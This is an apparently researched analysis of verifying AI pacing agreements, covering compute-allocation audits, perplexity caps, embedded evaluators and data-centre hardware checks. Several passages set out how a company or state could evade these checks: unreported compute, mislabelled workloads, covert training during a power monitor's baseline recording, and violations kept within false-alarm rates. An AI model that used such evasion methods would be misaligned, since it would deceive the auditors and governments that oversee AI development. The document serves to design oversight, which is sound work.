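| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones | 126 days |

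The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the rough agreement between the columns is not independent confirmation. Lifland says the uncertainty is high and assumes, generously, that companies would start in January 2027 and apply the longer wait to every small improvement. Even so, neither set of figures comes near the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain. Gould and Bostock attribute the short delay to researchers continuing to work during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

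*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) makes the same point about the 14-day wait with a simpler calculation. It assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would delay reaching that level by 84 days if all progress stopped during each wait, and by less otherwise.

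The pretraining delay has a small effect because of what Lifland calls a "software overhang". While a training run is delayed, researchers keep finding better ways to train. As an illustration, if better methods tripled what each chip-hour achieves every year, a run that started six weeks late would get about 13 percent more out of the same chips (3 to the power 6/52 is about 1.13), and one that started a year late would get three times as much. Much of the progress that the delay seemed to prevent therefore arrives all at once when training resumes. In the meantime, a rival may steal the new methods.

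This mechanism is sound if research continues at nearly full speed without the new model. But researchers learn things from large training runs that they cannot learn from small experiments, and if models now do much of the research, postponing a better model also postpones some of its discoveries. Both effects would make a training delay more useful. On the other hand, a company that postpones a training run can give the idle chips to its researchers, which would speed up software progress. Lifland's claim that software progress keeps accumulating when only training is delayed is therefore probably right for a delay of weeks, but the loss of new models would matter much more in a halt lasting years.

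Measuring the delay only in calendar time also understates what Anthropic did. The stated purpose of the delay was to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment, and six weeks of that work may be worth more than three days. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work, which directly slows software progress.

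### Accounting for compute

To slow software progress, a company has to reduce its research, and the most measurable input to research is compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026) give the details in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a week later.

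The process begins with a log of every workload, meaning a particular job on AI chips. For each one, the company records how many chip-hours it took, on what kind of chip, when and for whom. For a research job, the company also records the code and data, any further jobs it started, and the AI agent that launched it, if one did. When a model is answering requests, the company records which model it is, the amount of text, and whether the results will be used in later training. The log also includes the conversation itself unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

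The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate capabilities workloads from all others. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, so a project that improves both safety and capability counts against the limit. They admit that many cases are borderline. The company also estimates how many of its chips were idle.

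Then, perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the share of compute in each category, how it arrived at the figures, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each disclosure also describes a random sample, weighted by compute, of perhaps 30 projects that the company has classified as unrelated to capabilities.

The sample gives some idea of how likely detection is. Suppose that a share x of this supposedly harmless compute is really going into capabilities, and that a reader can always recognise such a project from its description. The chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions exposes it is 1 − (1 − x)^30:

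| Share mislabelled | One report | Six reports (about three months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 97% |
| 5% | 79% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 96% | More than 99% |

Regular reports would therefore soon reveal even small amounts of mislabelling if the descriptions were honest. But the company writes the descriptions, so someone has to compare them with the code and logs.

The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company is not using any other compute. Records can help a great deal with the first task. The second is harder, because auditors cannot use a company's own database to find what the company left out of it. They would need an independent count of the chips and, ideally, an independent record of the chips' activity. Engineers have proposed devices such as network taps to record that activity.

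Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial filings or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. The added liability would raise the penalty C in the deterrence condition. They also expect it to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully before signing.

Some of this has already begun. In September, Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it planned to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

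### From 66 percent to 20 percent

Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with a company that cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66 percent to 20 percent. The 66 percent apparently includes 64 percent for the research itself and 2 percent for customer requests whose results the company later trains on.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
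| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else, including safety research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

If the company owns the equivalent of a million H100s, the number used for capabilities research falls from 660,000 to 200,000. Most of the rest serve paying customers, so the company does less research but keeps earning money. This makes the plan easier to accept than a shutdown, but also easier to reverse, since the company can move the same chips back to research whenever it likes.

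A cap on the share of compute used for research still lets the amount grow. If the company's chip fleet grows 3.3 times, 20 percent of the new fleet will equal the 66 percent of the old fleet that research used before. Because chip production is rising and better methods get more out of each chip, a fixed 20 percent cap would slow research less every year. A lasting slowdown would need a falling percentage or a limit on chip-hours.

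The accuracy of the audit matters too. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. With further auditing measures, they argue, the error could stay at about 6 percent even under that pressure. This is an estimate of how far a disclosure could be wrong despite the audit, and what it implies for a 20 percent cap depends on the base:

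| What the 6 percent is a share of | True capabilities research when the company reports 20% | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | Up to 26% | 30% |
| The compute reported as capabilities research | Up to 21.2% | 6% |

The first reading seems more natural, because the disclosures give every figure as a share of total compute, and hidden or mislabelled work could come from any part of it. On that reading, a regulator would have to set the reported limit at 14 percent to be sure that the true share was no more than 20 percent. The slowdown would still be large, since even a true share of 26 percent would be a cut of three fifths from 66 percent.

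But a 6 percent error in a count of a million chips is 60,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they could repeat the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024 (about 3.8 × 10^25 operations), in under three weeks. An error of that size is tolerable if the aim is to slow a whole industry, but not if one moderately large secret run would break the agreement.

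Timing is less of a problem. Suppose a company abandons the cap the day after a report, and the next report and its audit take four weeks. In those four weeks at 66 percent, it does as much computing for research as it would in about 13 weeks at 20 percent, so it gains roughly nine weeks of work at the capped rate. Its rivals can return to full speed as soon as they find out, but whether they can still catch up depends on how much progress the company makes with the extra work. During very rapid self-improvement, that might be a lot.

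A company could get around the accounts by using compute that the auditors don't know about, getting research done on someone else's machines, or labeling capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen worry that the last two could happen without anyone deciding to lie, as staff learn which labels cause the least trouble. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might deceive the executives.

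### Whether every pacing rule needs the accounts

Lifland argues that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching off the chips requires this kind of accounting, because a company could otherwise get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden thing on unmonitored compute. Even a rule that only requires safeguards has to specify what happens if a company lacks them. Usually the company must then stop training or stop using the model, and somebody has to check that it has stopped.

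A waiting period before a new model is used for capabilities research would be hard to verify. An auditor would have to know which model each workload runs and what the work is for, and rule out that the company is getting the same help from a publicly available model, whether its own or a competitor's. A limit on model capability is also hard to verify. Anyone with access can test a declared model, but ruling out an undeclared one requires a full account of the compute.

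Some rules are easier to verify because they are coarse. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model to the public. Verifying a limit on how many chips a company owns requires a count of the chips but no record of what they do. A delay in pretraining a giant model may need only a rough check, because such a run occupies a large block of chips for a long time. Apart from a very tight limit on chips, however, these rules do little to slow software progress.

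"Required" is also too strong because an agreement needs only enough chance of detection to deter cheating, and a company would gain little by cheating on a 14-day wait. An evaluator who walks around the offices and talks to staff might be enough of a deterrent without any database. The bigger the slowdown, the more a company gains by cheating, and the closer Lifland's claim comes to being literally true. Lifland's wording is sometimes softer ("or at least highly desirable"), and the post's stated confidence is medium.

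Full accounts would not settle when companies should slow down. Amodei wants the government to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers a cap on research compute that applies all the time. An auditor can check a cap by counting compute, but deciding whether safeguards are good enough takes judgment, and Lifland expects those judgments to be contested given the state of the science. He still thinks the government should have the power to make them. The drawback of a cap is that it restrains careful and careless companies equally.

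### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI wanted to limit the capability of the models directly, and its chief scientist suggested a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining. The model reads a passage it has never seen and assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

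loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI's test text is internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the losses, from which the perplexities follow if the logarithms are natural ones:

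| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to train models below a certain loss until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so a limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute, which loosens as methods improve. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes her and welcomes the figures, but objects that they cover at most half of what makes a model capable.

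Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but judged loss inadequate as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers to teach it to solve problems and write code. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan uses. Kaplan warned that if companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

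OpenAI's own graph supports the objection. Mowshowitz points out that it shows GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at nearly the same loss, even though they were released almost three years apart. Except for one larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 would therefore not have shown up in this measure. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, starting with GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would restrict development more now than it would have then.

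Data on models whose weights anyone can download give a rough estimate of how much a perplexity cap would slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models with the same perplexity and found that newer ones were still more capable, with scores rising about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap, or between 16 and 34 months given the statistical uncertainty (35 to 75 percent). Ivanov doubts that the result fully applies to the leading companies, which would also have a strong reason to spend more on the stages after pretraining once pretraining was capped. Halving the speed of progress is therefore best treated as the most a perplexity cap could do.

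The second objection is that the companies' scores are not comparable. Each company tests on its own private code, and models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. An outside body could probably fix this by keeping one secret set of texts, running every company's models on it and measuring the loss per character. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, which suggests that the choice of text is not critical. The companies would have to trust that body with access to unreleased models, and it could test only the models they gave it.

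Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. OpenAI published them without being promised anything in return, and Anthropic released its own figures 12 days later. This is a small precedent, but both companies evidently considered this much disclosure acceptable.

### Evaluators and auditors

Embedded evaluators are the only part of these plans that gives outsiders a regular view from inside the companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic's September plan was to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they could check safety practices, report incidents and track the main measurements.

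Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes the first arrangement, under which six METR staff have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

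METR used such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and it said so publicly even though it depends on Anthropic for access.

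Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This is the trade-off between detection and disclosure that Coe and Vaynman describe. Using an outside evaluator eases it, because METR can examine the secrets and publish only its conclusion. Competitors then learn how fast Anthropic is moving but not its methods. They have to trust METR, though, which is easier for an American company than for a foreign government. OpenAI's right to ask for delays has a different drawback, because it restores some of the lag that evaluators remove in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

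A few evaluators also cannot account for hundreds of thousands of chips. They can ask why a project exists, read internal messages and notice when staff are evasive, which no database can do. But they would still need compute records to know whether they had seen everything, and other methods, such as interpretability, to judge what the models had learned.

The US government's contribution so far is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the companies' instructions as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Altman hopes that discussion of perplexity can help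 with the standards the companies promised to develop under the accord.

The White House added deadlines in December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies will have to choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors must check.

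## Checking what data centres run

An auditor has to trust a company's compute records unless there is evidence from outside the company to check them against. Checking is even harder between the United States and China, because each government would suspect the other of helping its companies to lie, and neither would let foreign inspectors read its companies' models, code or customer messages. Several groups of engineers are therefore designing equipment to show what a data centre's chips have been doing while revealing almost nothing else.

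In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published an early design in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of the snapshots to check whether they matched the training the owner had declared. Later designs collect the evidence in other ways but still rely on sampling.

The arithmetic is the same as for the sampled descriptions in a company's compute reports. If a fraction r of the records would show a violation, the chance that s random checks all miss it is

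(1 − r)^s.

With r = 1 percent and s = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad record:

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are bad | Chance of detection if 0.1% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre, so 300 checks work as well on a million chips as on ten thousand. But even 0.1 percent of a million chips is a thousand chips. Inspectors who repeated the 300 checks every day would have a 95 percent chance of noticing those thousand chips within ten days. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, the chips would by then have done less than 1 percent of the computing used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

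These figures assume that every check of a violation detects it. If only half do, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of catching a 1 percent violation, instead of 95 percent. The figures also assume that the records cover everything the chips did, which is much harder to ensure.

### Taps, commitments and a sealed room

Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a system that governments could add to existing data centres. It is a working draft, written to attract corrections. One government owns or controls the data centre, and a rival government, the verifier, wants to check it. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would be the verifier of the other's sites. The system works as follows:

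1. The parties divide the chips into units of perhaps a few hundred. Data can enter or leave a unit only through cables that both sides have inspected.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the passing data and turns every group of packets into a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
3. Both sides receive the hashes. The owner computes them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent out nothing else.
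4. The owner keeps the original data and writes a list of what each batch of hashes represents, such as one answer to one customer. The hashes commit the owner to those data, because any later change would produce a different hash.
5. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice down a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data centre.
6. The owner supplies the matching data. Machines in the room confirm that the data produce the recorded hashes, then run the declared job again on the declared model to see whether it gives the same output.
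7. The machines test whether the agreement allowed the job, for example by checking that the model is on a permitted list. If all is well, they release only the hashes they checked. If not, they point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

If the sample includes a customer's question about tax, the verifier learns that a permitted model answered a request but does not see the question, the answer or the model. The verifier can also use the number of hashes to estimate how much traffic each unit handles. Because the records stay inside the owner's building, this design weakens Daley's objection that the same records expose both violations and secrets, but only if the sealed room is as secure as Cankaya intends.

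The taps themselves should be cheap. Cankaya's earlier research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), puts the initial cost of tapping a data centre's links to the outside world at under 0.01 percent of the centre's cost, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from Oxford, estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. For the whole system, including the sealed rooms and physical security, Cankaya gives only targets. The system should cost less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent, and take weeks or months to install.

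Step 6 is harder than it sounds, because running the same job twice can give slightly different results. Computers round their numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digit, which can occasionally change which word a model produces. Cankaya argues that the owner can avoid this by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the number of requests the chips handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the output of one small model, Qwen3 4B. A method called DiFR instead tolerates small differences by testing statistically whether the declared model could plausibly have produced the recorded answer.

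In a comment on the draft, a reader objected that exact repetition depends on every layer of software, and that any update could silently break it. Cankaya replied that the common systems for running models already give repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader then conceded the point for models answering requests, but not for training.

### What each side has to trust

Neither government would trust a chip supplied by the other, and taking the chip apart would not prove it was safe. Researchers have built sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the layout intact and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear verification have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review of the field that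 found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Under Cankaya's design, each side therefore trusts only its own processors, and the parts that both sides must trust do no computing. For example, the device that copies the light in a fibre can be two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

| Part of the system | What the owner fears | What the verifier fears | Main safeguard |
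|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | A tap could send out secrets | A tap could misreport the traffic | Both sides see everything the tap sends, and each computes the hashes |
| Link to the verifier | Tiny changes in timing or light could carry a hidden message | The owner could alter the hashes on the way | The owner re-sends the signal in a clean form, and the verifier's device compares it with the original |
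| Sealed room | The verifier's machines could leak data or models | The owner's machines could approve a forbidden job | Several parties' machines must agree before anything leaves |
| Boundary of each unit | Guards or inspectors could steal secrets | A hidden cable or radio could bypass the taps | Sensors, cameras, random inspections and mixed teams of guards |

The sealed room would hold at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Powerful AI chips are too complex for anyone to vouch for, so a small trusted processor would send the heavy computing to an untrusted chip without giving it the result the owner had claimed. The chip could then match that result only by doing the computation.

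The boundary around the owner's chips can tolerate small leaks. If a unit produces 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, a hidden radio link of one kilobit a second could carry only about 30 of those tokens each second, so it would be nearly useless for secret work on any significant scale. The sealed room needs a far stricter standard because the verifier's machines inside it handle the owner's models and data, and Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might be as small as three racks of servers, which would make it easier to guard.

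The whole system depends on guards and inspections, because hashes don't help if somebody can install an extra cable. It also covers only data centres that the verifier knows about, and finding hidden ones is a separate problem.

Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. In a zero-knowledge proof, the owner proves that a committed model produced a given output without showing the model to anyone. These proofs require a lot of computing. Using a system called zkLLM, one older Nvidia chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Checking only a sample of answers makes the method more practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05 percent of a fleet of 200,000, could make about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the declared answers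 were false. A model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance, if proving time keeps growing with model size as it did in the zkLLM tests.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a newer proof system, FlashProve, and suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements on pacing. The owner would disclose less because no foreign machine would handle its data. But a proof that a permitted model wrote a certain answer does not show what the chips did for the rest of the day, so verification would still require the taps and the guarded boundary.

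### Faults and violations

Sampling deters cheating well partly because an owner who cheats wants to stay hidden, and to do so must pass every check. But this works only if a failed check is good evidence of cheating. A mismatch may also come from a cosmic ray that flips a bit or from a bug in the checking software. An owner who can always blame a malfunction has little to fear, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. American officials made the latter kind of mistake in the 1980s, when they used badly calibrated estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

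Cankaya distinguishes three ways in which a check can fail:

| What happens in the sealed room | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| The owner cannot supply the data, or the data do not match the hash | The owner has failed the check outright |
| The job, run again, gives a different output | The owner made a false declaration, or something went wrong technically |
| The parties' machines disagree with one another | One of the machines is faulty or dishonest, so nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins |

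Treating missing data as a failure is strict, because disks can break, but it gives the owner a good reason to keep spare copies.

A different output is the most ambiguous result, though repeating the test can help explain it. A random error should disappear on the second run, and a defective chip should spoil only the jobs that ran on it. If the same mismatch appears every time, the owner may have recorded the wrong software version. An honest owner should then be able to find the right version and reproduce the output, which is much harder for an owner that ran a different job.

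The parties would also need to know how often equipment fails by accident, which requires a long period of testing before the agreement depends on it. Suppose that one check in 1,000 fails by accident, and that the verifier makes 300 checks a day. In ten days an honest owner will have about three failures. An owner with violations in 1 percent of its records will have about 33, too many to put down to accident. But an owner with violations in 0.1 percent will have about six, and an honest owner will have six or more in roughly one ten-day period out of 12. After 30 days the violator will have about 18 failures and the honest owner about nine, and an honest owner would reach 18 only about once in 200 such periods. Accidental failures can therefore extend the detection time from ten days to a month or more, which matters if breakout is fast.

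The verifier's equipment can also abuse faults. It could deliberately give a wrong result to block the release of an answer, and the owner's enemies could read the blocked release as a one-bit signal. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate, and on a series of steps that each reveal more to investigators until the investigators can tell whether the cause was error or malice. The draft does not specify the steps and describes the choice of steps as partly a political question.

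Checking whether a model is on a permitted list gives a definite answer. An agreement might also ban certain uses, such as covert propaganda, and then something has to read the text and judge it. Cankaya would give this work to AI inspectors inside the sealed room. Readers of the draft replied that such inspectors would raise many false alarms, and that a cheating owner could keep its violations within the usual number of alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. This is a strong objection to using AI inspectors to enforce rules about use, but a much weaker objection to enforcing a list of permitted models.

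### Answering requests or training

The cheap taps are on the links to the outside world, which carry mostly text and files. Training happens largely over the connections between chips, where traffic is far heavier and harder to record. Cankaya therefore suggests verifying inference first, which means the running of finished models to answer requests, and relying on tests of the finished models until engineers can verify training too. Monitored chips would be allowed to do nothing except run permitted models.

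Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's effort into verifying that data centres run only inference. That kind of verification suits a complete pause in training. Verifying training itself is harder, but it would let governments permit some training within limits, which they may find easier to accept than a total ban.

Verified inference may not even stop all training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem. Making those attempts is inference, so chips that are supposed to serve customers could be doing part of a training run. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on this difficulty, lists three measures and estimates that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms:

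- accounting for more than 95 percent of the computation
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- checking outputs so closely that hidden messages could take up less than 0.01 percent of the traffic's capacity.

The essay's author thought such measures could probably provide at least an extra year if governments adopted them early enough, but knew of no prototype good enough to slow training substantially.

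The second measure looks especially difficult. To show that a memory holds no secrets, the verifier fills it with random data and then asks for parts of that data back. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole unit would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. At that speed, the chips could not finish one wipe before the next was due.

Electricity use offers another way to tell training from inference. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, Kimpson (2026) used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to idle time and permitted inference, then tested it on forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training. When Kimpson alternated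 training with permitted work to hide it, the model detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That is a better result than Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they thought it would probably be difficult to classify work from power use if a government was determined to hide it. But Kimpson chose the five disguises, and a government would look for others. The verifier would also receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour if 100,000 chips each set off one every 8.8 hours. The alarms would still help the verifier decide which records to examine in the sealed room.

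Kimpson also found a serious weakness in the monitor, which learns what is normal from a recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the mistake was obvious because the monitor sounded the alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle. But when the owner secretly ran training during the recording, the monitor could miss later training with no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording by some other means, such as recomputation.

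### Features built into the chips

Taps and sensors monitor a chip from outside. Designers could also build the chip itself to report its location, report what it is running, or block certain operations.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer messages from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. According to Scher and Thiergart, the check could reveal only the chip's general location and would spare the owner a visit from inspectors. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The method would need new chips, or an extra processor beside each existing chip, and probably better protection against tampering than chips now have.

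Usage reports are closer to everyday practice. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can already sign certificates identifying exactly which code is running. A customer can check the certificate before sending a private question, and an auditor can later compare it with the published code. OpenAI said in November that it was testing a service of this kind. A treaty inspector could use the same feature to confirm that a chip had run only approved software.

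The feature currently protects customers from the company that runs the servers. A government that owns the chips and can take them to a laboratory is a much more capable attacker, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand one. The certificates also depend on the manufacturer. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own governments. Beijing would have particular reason to doubt a certificate that depends on an American company's key.

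One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), goes further by adding programmable limits. It would put a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, much as in Shavit's scheme, or control which other chips it may communicate with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

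A simpler limit restricts how much data can leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. If the outside connection carries 400 kilobytes a second, it can send about 100,000 tokens of text each second. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. One full set of updates for a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 810 gigabytes and would take more than three weeks to send. Developers can compress the updates or send them less often, but the gap between what training needs and what the connection can carry is very large. The limit needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors never have to see the owner's code. It would restrict reinforcement learning much less, because the model's attempts at tasks can leave the group as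 ordinary text.

Limits of this kind can prevent a violation as well as reveal it. Governments may dislike that power, because they would be attaching a device to their most valuable computers that a rival might learn to use against them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, advise caution with any mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use.

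### Six independent layers

Baker and colleagues draw on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent ways to verify large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside them, namely network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one of the six could verify compliance alone if fully developed, but they recommend using several at once because each has a known weakness.

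Independence matters because it means that the chance of escaping every layer is the product of the chances of escaping each one. Suppose that each layer catches a violation 60 percent of the time. The chance of escaping four independent layers is 0.4^4, or 2.6 percent, so together they catch 97 percent of violations. This is enough to deter cheating when the gain from cheating unnoticed, G, is 95 and the penalty, C, is 5, because deterrence then requires a detection probability above 95 percent.

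The calculation fails if one weakness defeats several layers together. If there is a 10 percent chance that the owner has found a way around all four, the combined chance of detection falls to 88 percent, which is below the threshold. More layers with the same weakness cannot raise it above 90 percent. Some of Baker and colleagues' layers share weaknesses. Network taps and analogue sensors both rely on a secure place to analyse the results, so a flaw there would damage both. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a violation are loyal to the owner. A tap combined with a whistleblower programme is therefore likely to be more useful than a tap combined with a power meter, even if the meter is more accurate than the programme.

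More layers also produce more false alarms. If six layers each have a 2 percent chance of flagging an honest owner in a given period, the chance that at least one does is about 11 percent. It would make sense to treat an alarm from one layer as a reason to check more closely with the others, and to reserve penalties for cases that two or more layers confirm.

The methods differ greatly in what they demand of the parties:

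| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Disclosure cost | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay where they are | Staff at every site | Layout of the site and number of chips | Could start at once |
| Network taps and recomputation | Sampled traffic came from the declared job and model | Under 0.01% of the centre for outside links; target of 1–10% of the hardware for the whole system | Volume of traffic, unless the sealed room leaks | Target of weeks or months, once engineers have a tested design |
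| Zero-knowledge proofs | A committed model produced a given output | About 0.05% of the chips for 11,000 proofs a day on a small model | Usually the model's architecture | Still in research |
| Analogue sensors | Whether a chip is training or doing permitted work | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and trusted machines for analysis | How busy the chips are | Laboratory results; large-scale use needs manufacture and installation |
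| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | New chips or an added processor | General location only | After chip security improves |
| Signed usage reports | Which code a chip ran | Possibly replacing insecure chips | Identity of the code, unless the analysis is confidential | Some features exist now; security against states may take years |
| Programmable limits | A chip cannot exceed a set limit | A secure processor and enclosure for each chip | Little information, but some control over the chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then retrofitting |
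| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Low | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Varies with the agencies' access | Mostly existing agencies | Whatever spies can find, with no agreed limit | In use now |

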